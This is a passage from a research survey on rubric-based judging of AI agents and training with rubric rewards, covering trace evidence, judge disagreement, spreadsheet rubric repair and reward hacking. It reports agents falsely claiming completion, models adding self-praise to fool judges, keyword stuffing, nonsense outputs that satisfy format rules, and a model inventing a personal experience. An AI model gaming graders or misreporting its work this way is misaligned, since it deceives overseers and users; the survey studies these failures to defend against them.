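To check criteria about an agent's actions, the judge needs the trace. If the trace isn't available, the rubric writer should test the result of the action instead or delete the criterion. Rewording the criterion as "says that it consulted the Chase account" would make it checkable, but would reward the agent for claiming to have consulted the account, whether or not it did.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate computers and phones. The judge can use an agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but can't mark a requirement as met on that statement alone. In tests on three benchmarks, the judge rejected about 80% of false reports of completion.

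This judge also inspects the device before it writes the rubric. If a user asks an agent to save a note, the judge first finds out where the app stores its notes. It can then write a criterion it will be able to check, namely that the note is still there after the agent finishes. Sun and colleagues don't make the folder itself a requirement, because that would be an invented criterion.

### Mistakes that remain when the evidence is complete

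Even on criteria screened for missing evidence, Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Judges sometimes gave credit for a criterion that was only partly met, and sometimes added requirements the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording or an explanation.

Peng and colleagues found that three strong judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made different mistakes. Errors overlapped between pairs of judges by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding work. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one. A developer who tests a judge on one kind of work therefore can't assume that it will be equally strict on another.

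The low overlap suggests that a vote among different models would correct many errors. Peng and colleagues instead tested having one model vote several times. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and the remaining errors were those the model made consistently.

Sauron's remaining errors also came mainly from interpretation. It disagreed with the human verdict on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and in all but three of these cases the dispute was about how to read the criterion. One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron did not. The writer could have prevented this by saying whether the year was necessary. (The section on spreadsheet tasks returns to verdicts that change with ambiguous wording.)

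### What the evidence costs

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron cost about $3 per task, compared with $0.76 for the judge that read only the reply. At those rates, 10,000 attempts, a small number in training, would cost about $30,000 with Sauron and $7,600 with the reply-only judge. Running Sauron on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna would reduce the $30,000 to about $780 with only a moderate loss of accuracy, so a developer with a limited budget should probably give a cheaper model better evidence.

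A judge can also save money by reading less. Giving Sauron the whole trace at once raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. Investigating each criterion separately raised the cost by 63% and slightly lowered F1.

Sauron could share evidence across criteria without losing accuracy, perhaps because it looks up short passages and gives each criterion its own verdict. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that judging four or five criteria in one call made every tested model less accurate on coding work, often by ten points or more. Their judges had to read traces averaging 49,400 tokens (word fragments) and decide all the criteria together.

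Selective reading saves less when a criterion concerns the entire trace. On TRAIL, a set of real agent errors, the judge had to check the entire trace for each kind of error. Sauron was more accurate than Gandalf on this set, but it cost $841 compared with Gandalf's $441.

### When the judge cannot decide

Even a judge with tools will sometimes fail to find the evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge report this and let the developer choose how it affects the score. Suppose the house-fund goal is worth 2 points, the Amazon total 5 and the Chase lookup 3. If the judge can see the saved data but not the trace, it can confirm the goal but can't decide the other two criteria.

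| Treatment of undecided criteria | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out of the total | 2/2 (100%) |
| Give half the points | 6/10 (60%) |
| Give no points | 2/10 (20%) |
| Correct score with all the evidence | 5/10 (50%) |

Leaving out the criteria that the judge cannot check gives a perfect score to a report with the wrong total. In training, it could also reward an agent for working in ways that leave no record. Giving no points for these criteria removes that incentive but denies the agent credit for consulting the Chase account. Giving half points comes closest to the correct score here, but only by chance, since the agent could just as easily have met both criteria.

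The best choice depends on how the developer will use the score. Sun and colleagues' judge marks each requirement as met, not met or unknown, and gives no verdict on an attempt if the unknown requirements could change the result. On the three benchmarks, it reached a verdict on 70% to 82% of attempts, and 89% to 95% of those verdicts were correct. When undecided attempts were counted as failures, it accepted 5% to 14% of the attempts that had actually failed, compared with 15% to 28% for a judge that read the recorded observations in a single pass.

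This caution did not always make it reject more good work than other judges did. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it accepted 87.9% of the successful attempts, more than either of the other two judges in the test. But on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, it accepted only 60%, while a judge that wrote its own checking programs accepted 72.5%. Losing some good attempts is reasonable for someone selecting training examples, who can discard a few. On a benchmark, though, a model would lose points for successful work because of what the judge failed to find.

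Sauron has no "unknown" verdict, so if it runs out of time or budget, it marks the remaining criteria as not met and flags that evidence was missing. When it finds that a criterion can't be verified, it must also explain what was wrong or missing so people can repair the rubric. Defaulting to "not met" caused only two of its 65 disagreements with the human verdicts, but it would matter more with less evidence or a smaller budget. A developer who ignored the flags would then mistake the judge's failures for the agent's.

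The same default is lenient for penalties. Suppose a criterion takes away 5 points if the agent sent a message the user had not requested. If the judge can't tell whether this happened and marks the criterion as not met, the agent loses nothing. The writer can reverse this by giving 5 points for "sent only the messages that the user requested", which the agent earns only if the judge can confirm it.

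## Spreadsheet tasks: finding missing criteria by comparing attempts

Better evidence helps a judge apply a rubric's criteria, but it doesn't make up for missing ones. Researchers at Microsoft look for them by having several models attempt the same task and comparing the attempts. If two attempts differ in a way that matters to the user but get the same score, the rubric probably lacks a criterion.

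*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta et al., 2026) tested the method on spreadsheet tasks. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, while rubrics that a model wrote without the method passed 42.6%. However, this improvement came from giving the rubric writer a more detailed prompt and showing it how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, not from comparing attempts. Comparing attempts did reveal missing criteria and errors in the benchmark's own solutions, but it can't reveal a mistake that every attempt shares.

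### A rubric that looks complete

In the paper's invented example, a user has a small sales workbook and asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet, with the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt adds up each row with a formula. Another calculates the same totals but pastes them in as fixed numbers. A third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

| Criterion | Formulas | Fixed numbers | Formulas and a restyled header |
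|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet has a Total column | met | met | met |
| Each total is the sum of that row's months | met | met | met |
| No other sheet is modified | met | met | depends on the judge |

The attempts with formulas and with fixed numbers get the same score, but the formulas are more useful because they will update if the user later corrects the sales for July, while the fixed totals will be wrong. The score for the restyled header depends on whether the judge thinks a change of style counts as modifying the sheet.

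A reader would probably approve this rubric, because each criterion matches something the user requested. A missing criterion has no wording to criticise, so the reader has to imagine a bad attempt that would still pass. Asking a model what is missing doesn't solve the problem, because models may find an omission in nearly every rubric, as they did on HealthBench Professional.

Two changes would repair the rubric. A new criterion could be "The totals update when the monthly values change", which the fixed numbers would fail. The last criterion could become "No values, formulas or formatting change on any other sheet", which the restyled header would fail.

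Comparing attempts can suggest a criterion, but someone still has to decide whether the task calls for it. The user did not ask for formulas, but most people who use spreadsheets would expect them. The user probably wouldn't care, though, if one attempt had made the new column blue.

### How the method works

RubricCraft starts with a rubric by an expert or a model and tests it in five steps:

1. Models from different companies attempt the task with different settings. The attempts should vary in quality, because attempts that are all equally good or equally bad reveal few differences.
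2. A judge marks every attempt against every criterion and records its evidence. The result is a table like the one above, with a row for each criterion and a column for each attempt.
3. Another model looks for suspicious patterns in the table and for differences between attempts that no criterion covers. It also estimates how much each defect affects the score.
4. A further model repairs the defects by adding, rewording, merging or deleting criteria. The total number of points stays the same.
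5. The judge marks the same attempts again. Since the attempts have not changed, a consistent change in their scores must come from the rubric.

The cycle repeats until the rubric passes the checks or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Software engineers use a similar method called differential testing, in which they give the same input to several programs that should behave identically and investigate any disagreement. They can usually compare the outputs exactly, but with spreadsheets a model has to judge which differences matter, and it can be wrong.

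### Four defects and their patterns

Hasanbeig and colleagues define four defects by what happens when a judge applies the rubric to a set of attempts.

| Defect | Pattern in the table | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair criterion | Attempts that do what the user asked fail it | Reword it |
| Missing criterion | Attempts differ in an important way, but no row reflects the difference | Add a criterion |
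| Criterion that separates nothing | Every attempt gets the same verdict | Merge or delete it, if the task doesn't need it |
| Vague or uncheckable criterion | The verdict changes when the judge marks the same attempt again or sees the criterion reworded | Tie it to something the judge can check |

These patterns are only warnings. A criterion that most attempts fail may be unfair or just difficult, so the method re-examines the evidence for each failure before changing anything.

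*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives a clear example of unfair criteria. A hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, depending on the judge, while a model-written checklist passed at most 4.2%. Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report tested for something outside the required output, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Correct reports kept failing, which was a good sign that the checklist was at fault.

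#### Criteria that everyone passes

A criterion that every attempt meets doesn't help rank those attempts, but it may still belong in the rubric. If all three attempts had left the other sheets alone, the criterion that protects those sheets wouldn't have affected the ranking. But without it, a later model could delete a sheet and lose no points. This matters even more in training, where a model may learn to do things that none of the original attempts did.

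A repair can go too far, as in the paper's own example. Its diagram merges the criteria for the Total column and for the correct sums as redundant, because all three attempts meet both. But an attempt could add the column and get the sums wrong. The merged criterion would bundle the two requirements and give that attempt no credit for the column.

A criterion can also stop distinguishing good attempts from bad ones as models improve. *Rubricon* acknowledges that this may happen to its rubrics once models are stronger than those in its experiments. A developer can then add harder criteria and keep the old ones as minimum requirements.

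A rubric can separate models more widely and still be worse at telling correct work from incorrect work. On the spreadsheet tasks, the best and worst models' average scores differed by 10.2 percentage points under the ordinary model-written rubrics and by 4.9 under RubricCraft. But RubricCraft scored the GPT-6 Astra spreadsheets that the benchmark's checker marked correct 18.0 points above those the checker marked incorrect, compared with 12.2 points for the ordinary rubrics.

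### Results on 259 spreadsheet tasks

The tasks came from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark in which AI models repair workbooks, build financial models and fill in templates. The typical task has 142 cells to get right and 6,374 to leave unchanged. The benchmark's own checking program compares each submitted workbook with a reference solution.

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each completed 259 tasks, producing 777 workbooks in total. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the workbooks on a scale from 0 to 4, with 3.5 as the pass mark. It used either a RubricCraft rubric or a comparison rubric that it had written from the task and the original workbook. The instruction for the comparison rubric was simply to "write a grading rubric for the following task".

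The researchers called a workbook wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference, and nearly complete if at least 95% did.

| Result | RubricCraft | Comparison rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a wrong workbook (312 workbooks) | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Failed a workbook the benchmark accepts (190) | 0% | 2.6% |
| Failed a nearly complete workbook (331) | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Tied two unequal workbooks or ranked them wrongly (258 pairs) | 34.1% | 53.9% |

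RubricCraft therefore passed 92 of the 312 wrong workbooks, while the comparison rubrics passed 133. RubricCraft also failed fewer good workbooks, so a stricter standard alone does not explain the difference.

RubricCraft's writer, however, was given a more detailed prompt and the differences between the original workbook and the reference solution, which showed which cells should change and what they should contain. The writer of the comparison rubric had to work this out.

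The main RubricCraft rubrics also came from only one attempt per task, so there were no attempts to compare. To see what each stage contributed, the researchers had the judge grade GPT-6 Astra's workbooks for 242 tasks three times with each of four sets of rubrics. The table shows how many of the 105 wrong workbooks passed, averaged over the three gradings.

| Rubric | Wrong workbooks passed |
|---|---|
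| Comparison rubric | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% |
| Draft repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| Draft repaired using attempts by three models | 40.6% |

The first draft was about as good as the version repaired with one attempt, so the improvement over the comparison rubric came from the better prompt and the reference solution.

The comparison rubrics were 4.9 times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the fixes that the benchmark required (57% versus 46%), so missing criteria don't explain the difference either. But they also contradicted more of the benchmark's requirements (14.0% versus 2.6%). A long rubric can mention most of the necessary fixes and still pass bad work if it specifies the wrong values or gives too few points to the important cells.

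The judge also needed to see the values the formulas produced, which were missing at first because the models had saved their workbooks without them. In one workbook, a model treated a bond's entire final payment of $15,900 as interest, which turned a gain of $825 into $15,825. Without the calculated values, the judge gave this workbook full marks. After the researchers recalculated it in Excel, the same judge with the same rubric gave it 2.7 out of 4 and identified the errors. All the results above come from recalculated workbooks, except on nine tasks that compare formulas.

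### What varied attempts revealed

In a separate experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired the first drafts using the attempts by all three models, which changed 29 of the 259 rubrics. Repair with a single attempt had changed 30, but only nine rubrics changed in both experiments, so the varied attempts exposed defects in 20 rubrics that had passed the check with one attempt.

Some of these defects were missing criteria. On 27 tasks where the varied attempts led to repairs, the rubrics' coverage of required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs based on one attempt produced no such gain.

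The researchers then had AI agents audit 19 of the 20 repairs that only the varied attempts had prompted. The agents judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

This helps explain why the rubrics repaired with three models' attempts passed more "wrong" workbooks. A rubric that no longer requires an incorrect value from the reference will pass workbooks that the benchmark counts as wrong. On the tasks with these repairs, the share of GPT-6 Astra's supposedly wrong workbooks that passed rose from 11% to 61%. Only 19 workbooks were involved, but they account for nearly all of the increase in the table. Some of the newly accepted workbooks were correct, while others passed because a repair had made the rubric worse.

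The audit covered only tasks where the attempts had already exposed a problem, so the 11 faulty references don't show that more than half of the benchmark's solutions are wrong. The auditors were themselves language models, which may make the same mistakes as the models that attempted the tasks. People with spreadsheet experience would need to check the disputed cells to confirm that the references are faulty.

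#### When the reference is only one good answer

Even a correct reference can cause grading errors if a checker treats it as the only correct answer. One task was to audit a workbook about a company buyout, which included replacing typed-in numbers that should be formulas. The reference kept one rate as a typed-in 0.053. A model replaced it with a link to another sheet, which calculated the same rate by adding 0.018 and 0.035.

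The benchmark's program counted this as an unwanted change. All 21 target cells were right, but the program failed the workbook because 46 of the 4,436 cells that should have stayed the same did not match. RubricCraft's rubric accepted equivalent links and gave the workbook full marks. The paper examines only one of the 46 cells, so the others may include real errors.

A rubric writer who sees a reference can similarly turn its incidental details into requirements. A rubric can limit this by making a match with the reference only one part of the score. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce a figure from a published paper, but the researchers did not consider a perfect copy enough for a successful replication. The judge saw the original figure, and the rubric covered five things, including how closely the attempt matched that figure, whether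 the experiment tested the paper's claim, and whether the agent had followed its instructions honestly.

A developer could also hide the reference from the rubric writer. The rubric would then be less likely to demand one particular solution, but it might contain factual errors, as the comparison rubrics for spreadsheets did. One compromise is to show the writer the reference and then test the rubric on good attempts that differ from it.

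### Mistakes that every attempt shares

Comparing attempts can't reveal a mistake they all contain. Suppose some of the July figures in the sales workbook are stored as text. Excel's SUM function ignores text in cells, so three attempts that rely on it will all leave those figures out and arrive at the same wrong totals.

A careful judge might notice the mistake and fail all three attempts on the criterion for correct sums. But a criterion that every attempt fails looks unfair, so the repair process might change it to "Each total equals the result of SUM for that row", which would require the mistake. In the experiment, at least one regression similarly made a rubric accept an error that all three models had made.

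Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fraction p of attempts has a certain fault and the attempts are independent, the chance that N attempts include both faulty and sound ones is:

P(difference) = 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

Comparing three attempts has a 75% chance of revealing a fault that affects half of all attempts, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects 5%. Ten attempts raise the second figure to 40%. Comparison can't reveal a fault when there is only one attempt or when every attempt has the fault. Models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so extra attempts by one model add less than these figures imply.

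The researchers can't rule out this problem in their results, because they tested the repaired rubrics on the same attempts they had used to repair them. A better test would use attempts by a model that had no part in the repair. Developers can also add deliberately damaged responses, or ask an expert to review every criterion that the process would relax because all the attempts failed it.

### What models leave out of rubrics

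*PaperBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce published AI research. Two engineers drafted each rubric and then revised it with an author of the paper being reproduced. This took many tens of hours per rubric.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, tested whether models could write rubrics for the same kind of work. They tried four methods of generating rubrics with two models, then compared the criteria and scores with those from existing rubrics. The best method's scores came close to the human baseline, but the model-written rubrics were often too detailed, tended to give high scores and did not adapt well to different research fields.

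Such high scores could result from missing requirements, since an attempt loses no points for failing to do something the rubric doesn't check, or from a large number of easy criteria. For example, a rubric for reproducing an experiment might give a point for each file and setting but none for checking whether the results support the paper's claim. Hong and colleagues do not establish which explanation is right.

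Studies of other tasks show more of what models omit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that models often put minor details ahead of a response's main requirements. According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, judges' accuracy in this test rose by an average of 27% when human-written rubrics replaced the models' rubrics. Chen and colleagues also report that models pay too much attention to format and length, and overlook unstated requirements and whether the task is possible.

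A model may also propose a requirement and then leave it out of the rubric. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) distinguishes these omissions from requirements the model never proposed by generating a large pool of possible criteria before choosing a smaller set. It finds that selection is the main limit. Asking for more criteria won't help much in such cases, but comparing attempts might, because it shows which proposed criteria affect the scores.

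Model-written rubrics sometimes omit little. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, they covered 90.9% of 242 criteria that the software's maintainers had approved. The models had researched each task and followed writing principles that experts had reviewed. They also proposed 137 criteria that the maintainers' rubrics lacked, including 76 routine checks that human reviewers often leave unstated. Experts who later saw these additional criteria often agreed with them, so the human rubrics had omissions too.

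A rubric can overlap with an expert's and still be no use as a guide to improving the work. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found moderate overlap between expert rubrics and those written by Qwen3.8-27B, but revising responses to meet the model's criteria did not improve their scores on the expert rubrics at all.

The result can also depend on which rubric a model happens to write. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three generated rubrics for each coding task. The rubrics had almost the same average length, about 10.4 criteria, but switching between them changed the scores about four times as much as rejudging the work with the same rubric. A developer who repeats only the judging will therefore underestimate how uncertain the scores are.

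Experts can anticipate many faults without seeing any attempts. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists set out the necessary conditions for solving open research problems before they read any AI-written papers. Their rubrics covered most of the weaknesses they later found in the papers. The criticisms missing from the rubrics were mostly subjective, such as one expert's complaint that a paper did not tell a story. Comparing attempts might show that some papers tell a story and others don't, but an expert would still have to say what a good story looks like.

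## Early training on rubrics: self-praise, filler and keywords

Rubric scores became a common training reward in 2025, and developers soon reported similar problems. Models complimented the user's question, claimed to have met every requirement, and padded their answers with repetition.

Developers added criteria against these habits and reported that the criteria worked, but published no figures isolating their effect. Some of these criteria may also discourage models from expressing uncertainty. Other teams updated the rubric during training to counter new tricks as they appeared.

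### The first experiments

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Other models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version of the scoring, essential criteria carried 1.0 point, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and a response earned 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than those trained on ratings without a rubric, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well.

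GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% gain may reflect what that judge tends to score highly. The science test has an answer key, so the gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) shows a larger gap between the two kinds of test. Its method put some of the rubric's criteria in the model's prompt early in training and gradually removed them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on 500 HealthBench conversations rose from 23.4% to 56.4%, but its accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, rose only from 61.8% to 63.5%. The gap could be due to reward hacking, or the model may have learned to give clearer warnings or ask better questions without learning more medicine. The rubric score alone isn't enough to tell which.

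### Answers that praised themselves

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions. Early in training, the model began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The judge made the mistake, but the rubric allowed it because no criterion penalised such statements.

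The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The other required a complete response whose last sentence was not cut off.

In one example, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The model trained without the added criteria followed most jokes with a note about the requirements they met, then announced a revision of the second joke and repeated the whole set several times. The model trained with the criteria told five jokes and stopped, but all five involved fruit or vegetables instead of about half.

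He et al. write that the criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of examples. The share of responses that met every criterion on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but this gain came from the whole training method, which also included a judge trained on human marks. That training raised the judge's agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728.

The better judge also reduced the clutter. A user asked for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks. A model trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, tried to count its exclamation marks and then rewrote it again and again. A model trained with the better judge wrote only one invitation, but it used ten exclamation marks, an error that a program could easily have caught.

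### How large the penalty must be

Llama 4 Maverick earned a reward only if the judge marked every criterion as met, so one sentence of self-praise could lose it the whole reward. In a rubric that adds up points, one extra criterion against self-praise may be too weak to deter it.

Suppose a rubric has eight criteria worth one point each, and two responses each meet five of them. One response also contains a statement that it meets every requirement, which leads the judge to mark two more criteria as met.

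| Rule against self-praise | Plain response | Self-praising response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 (63%) | 7/8 (88%) |
| Ninth criterion worth 1 point | 6/9 (67%) | 7/9 (78%) |
| Ninth criterion worth 3 points | 8/11 (73%) | 7/11 (64%) |
| Score of zero for any self-praise | 5/8 (63%) | 0% |

If the criterion penalizes self-praise by only 1 point, self-praise still raises a response's total score, and training would continue to reinforce it. The penalty has to be larger than the number of points the response gains by misleading the judge.

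Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, chose to give such responses zero. Their team, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, built more than 10,000 rubrics and used them to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. In early runs that covered only a few skills, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a separate check for two of them:

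- Opening praise compliments the user's question in the first sentence, as in "This is a great question."
- Self-evaluation praises the response itself, for example by calling it "well-structured and comprehensive".

A response that did either scored zero, however good it was otherwise. Huang and colleagues report that this rule prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for the rule's effect alone. The finished model, Rubicon-preview (unrelated to *Rubricon*), averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence, judgement and instruction-following, up from 65.3 before training. Its score on IFEval, one of the instruction-following tests, fell from 83.6 to 81.7.

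One of the check's patterns is the word "this", followed by "response", "article", "document" or "content" and then a favourable description. If a user asks for feedback on an essay and the model replies "This article is well organised", the sentence fits the pattern even though it praises the user's work. A judge that applied the pattern literally would give useful feedback a score of zero. The rule should specify that it covers only praise of the model's own answer.

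The check also can't catch other kinds of faults. One of the team's rubrics rewards a plain, restrained style and puts authenticity ahead of technical correctness. In the published example, a user asks when the model has felt most alive. The original model explains that it has no personal experiences. The trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps on which its body was "a symphony of ache". The style isn't plain and the story is invented, but nothing in the rubric requires the model to be honest about what it is.

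### Keywords

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* illustrates the limits of simple rules with a request for a restaurant review that contains the word "delicious" five times. A program that only counts the word would accept a response that repeats it five times and says nothing about the restaurant. A rubric can add a criterion for coherence, which such a response would fail.

*IFDECORATOR* (2025) found similar nonsense in real training. A user asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. The answer had to be in capitals, with at least two phrases in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter y. The model replied "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with three phrases in italics. This met all three format rules but didn't answer the question.

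Adding a coherence criterion is not always enough. If the count is worth 5 points and coherence is worth 2, a response that only repeats the word still scores 5/7, or 71%. "Coherent" is also vague. A more precise criterion would be "Each use of 'delicious' describes a particular dish or drink". The program should still count the uses, because the user asked for five.

Many rubrics contain "mentions X" criteria, which can be almost as weak as a word count. The ibuprofen rubric from the first section gives 5 points to a response that "mentions bleeding risk". The table compares three ways to test for this.

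| Sentence in the response | Contains "bleeding risk" | Mentions bleeding risk | Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleeding risk is an important topic with these drugs." | met | met | not met |
| "There is no bleeding risk if you combine them." | met | met | not met |
| "Together, they make you more likely to bleed." | not met | met | met |

The criterion "Mentions bleeding risk" handles the third sentence better than the word count does, because a judge can recognise the idea even when it is worded differently. It is no better for the first two, which mention the risk without warning the patient. The last criterion works for all three because it states the whole claim the response must make.

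Criteria such as "addresses safety" should also state what the response must say. Shan and Shao warn that a model can learn to repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found in 2026 that stronger judges reduce exploitation of rubrics but don't end it. One of the remaining problems was "imprecise topical matching".

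### Rules that may discourage honest doubt

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released Kimi K2 in July 2025, also wrote rules against self-praise. Kimi K2 judged its own responses by comparing them in pairs. Its core criteria favoured responses that were clear and relevant, kept the conversation natural and engaging, and stayed objective. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it was good or how it had fulfilled the request.

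The developers warned that these criteria may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. They noted that the rules discourage disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate", and that the clarity criterion favours a single direct answer when a user asks for a recommendation. They did not say how large the effect was.

The two published rules don't mention doubt, so a judge has to interpret them broadly to penalise it. This could easily happen, because "This is a thorough answer" and "I can't be sure without knowing your dose" are both comments on the answer. But the second could stop a patient from relying on wrong advice. A safer rule would forbid praise of the question or the answer and explicitly allow the model to say what it doesn't know.

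Rules against filler carry a similar risk. Moonshot AI set a maximum length for each type of task, then cut off and penalised any response that exceeded it. This limits filler, but a model can stay under the maximum by leaving out a useful warning instead of filler.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a later approach, a scale from 1 to 7 for whether each part of the response is necessary. A response gets a 7 only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. The score drops for repetition, boilerplate and pleasantries, and for caveats that are there only to sound thorough. The scale therefore covers kinds of filler that nobody has listed in advance, and a caveat the user needs doesn't lower the score. The judge still has to decide which caveats the user needs, so the scale is harder to apply than a word limit.

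Rubric training does not always make answers longer. In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 80% of a set of 402 AdvancedIF prompts and tested it on the remaining 81. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30, while the average response shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733. The researchers also used the 81 test prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the improvement in score is probably somewhat overstated. The prompts also contain many explicit instructions, some of them about length, so padding may have raised scores less than it does on open-ended questions.

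### Updating the rubric during training

Huang and colleagues found their model's tricks by stopping to examine its responses, then used the new check in later training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) automated this kind of revision. During training, o3-mini compared pairs of responses and turned the differences between them into new criteria. The researchers set the number of comparisons to eight.

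Suppose one response to the kindergarten teacher contains only jokes, while another explains after each joke which instructions it followed. Comparing the two could produce the criterion "Gives the jokes without commentary on the instructions", even if nobody had expected such commentary. The next round of training would stop rewarding the commentary.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of general questions and another of expert questions. On both sets, two versions of their method did better than both fixed rubrics written by people and a judge's overall rating. The test rubrics stayed the same throughout and contained none of the new criteria, so new criteria that were easy to meet could raise a model's training score but not its test score.

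Like the comparison of spreadsheet attempts, this method can't reveal a habit that training has made universal, because every response in a pair will have it. If all the responses open with praise, for example, comparing them won't suggest a rule against praise. Developers can reduce this problem by including some responses from before training.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applied evolving rubrics to deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes a long answer with citations. Fixed rubrics are a particular problem here, because their writers can't list facts they haven't found. A rubric that changes during training can include such facts once the agent finds them. The agent's instructions also told it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and not to attach citations to filler.

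More recent systems look for reward hacking directly. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model examines individual responses during training for signs such as keyword stuffing and excessive length. It also considers how well a model of that size should perform at that stage, then decides whether the rubric needs a "patch" to fix a loophole or an "upgrade" to raise the standard. This distinction matters because high scores can mean either that the model is exploiting the rubric or that the criteria have become too easy for it.

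Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric can itself create feedback loops, in which the rubric and the model change together and move away from what people wanted. For instance, if the model that writes new criteria is biased towards confident prose, its criteria may reward confidence, the next responses may become more confident, and the model may then write more criteria that favour confidence.

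They propose a simple way to detect such changes. Developers keep a fixed and varied set of responses, score it at the start of training and score it again at intervals. For each criterion, they then calculate:

drift = 1 − correlation between the new scores and the original scores

A drift of 0 means the criterion still orders the responses as it did at the start. Shan and Shao suggest using human marks or a fixed judge as a reference, but they have not tested the measure. Some drift is expected when a developer has rewritten a criterion on purpose, so people still need to read the responses whose scores changed most and decide whether the new scores are better.

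## Medical and science training: higher rubric scores for worse answers

The developers who reported self-praise and filler in 2025 published few figures on how much these habits distorted the scores. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this by training a small model on medical and science questions and having three frontier models check its answers. With a weak judge, a growing share of the credit the model gained was for criteria it had not met. A strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but the answers still got worse. On medical questions, the three frontier models usually preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the untrained model's answers when they didn't.

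Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics, which mostly listed things to include and seldom penalised faults, caused the result. Later experiments support the result in medicine but are mixed in science. They also suggest that the way a rubric adds up its points is partly responsible.

### Two judges and a panel

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each subject. The 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts came from RubricHub, a collection with model-written rubrics. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

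GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which were used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects but cost much more to run.

The researchers also compared all five models with the marks of medical and science experts. The panel members' F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.81, about as high as agreement between human markers in similar studies. The strong judge scored 0.80, and the weak one scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The gap between the two judges widened once a model trained against them. A developer who saw only these F1 scores might reasonably choose the cheaper judge.

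### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on the same 300 prompts and looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous test. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

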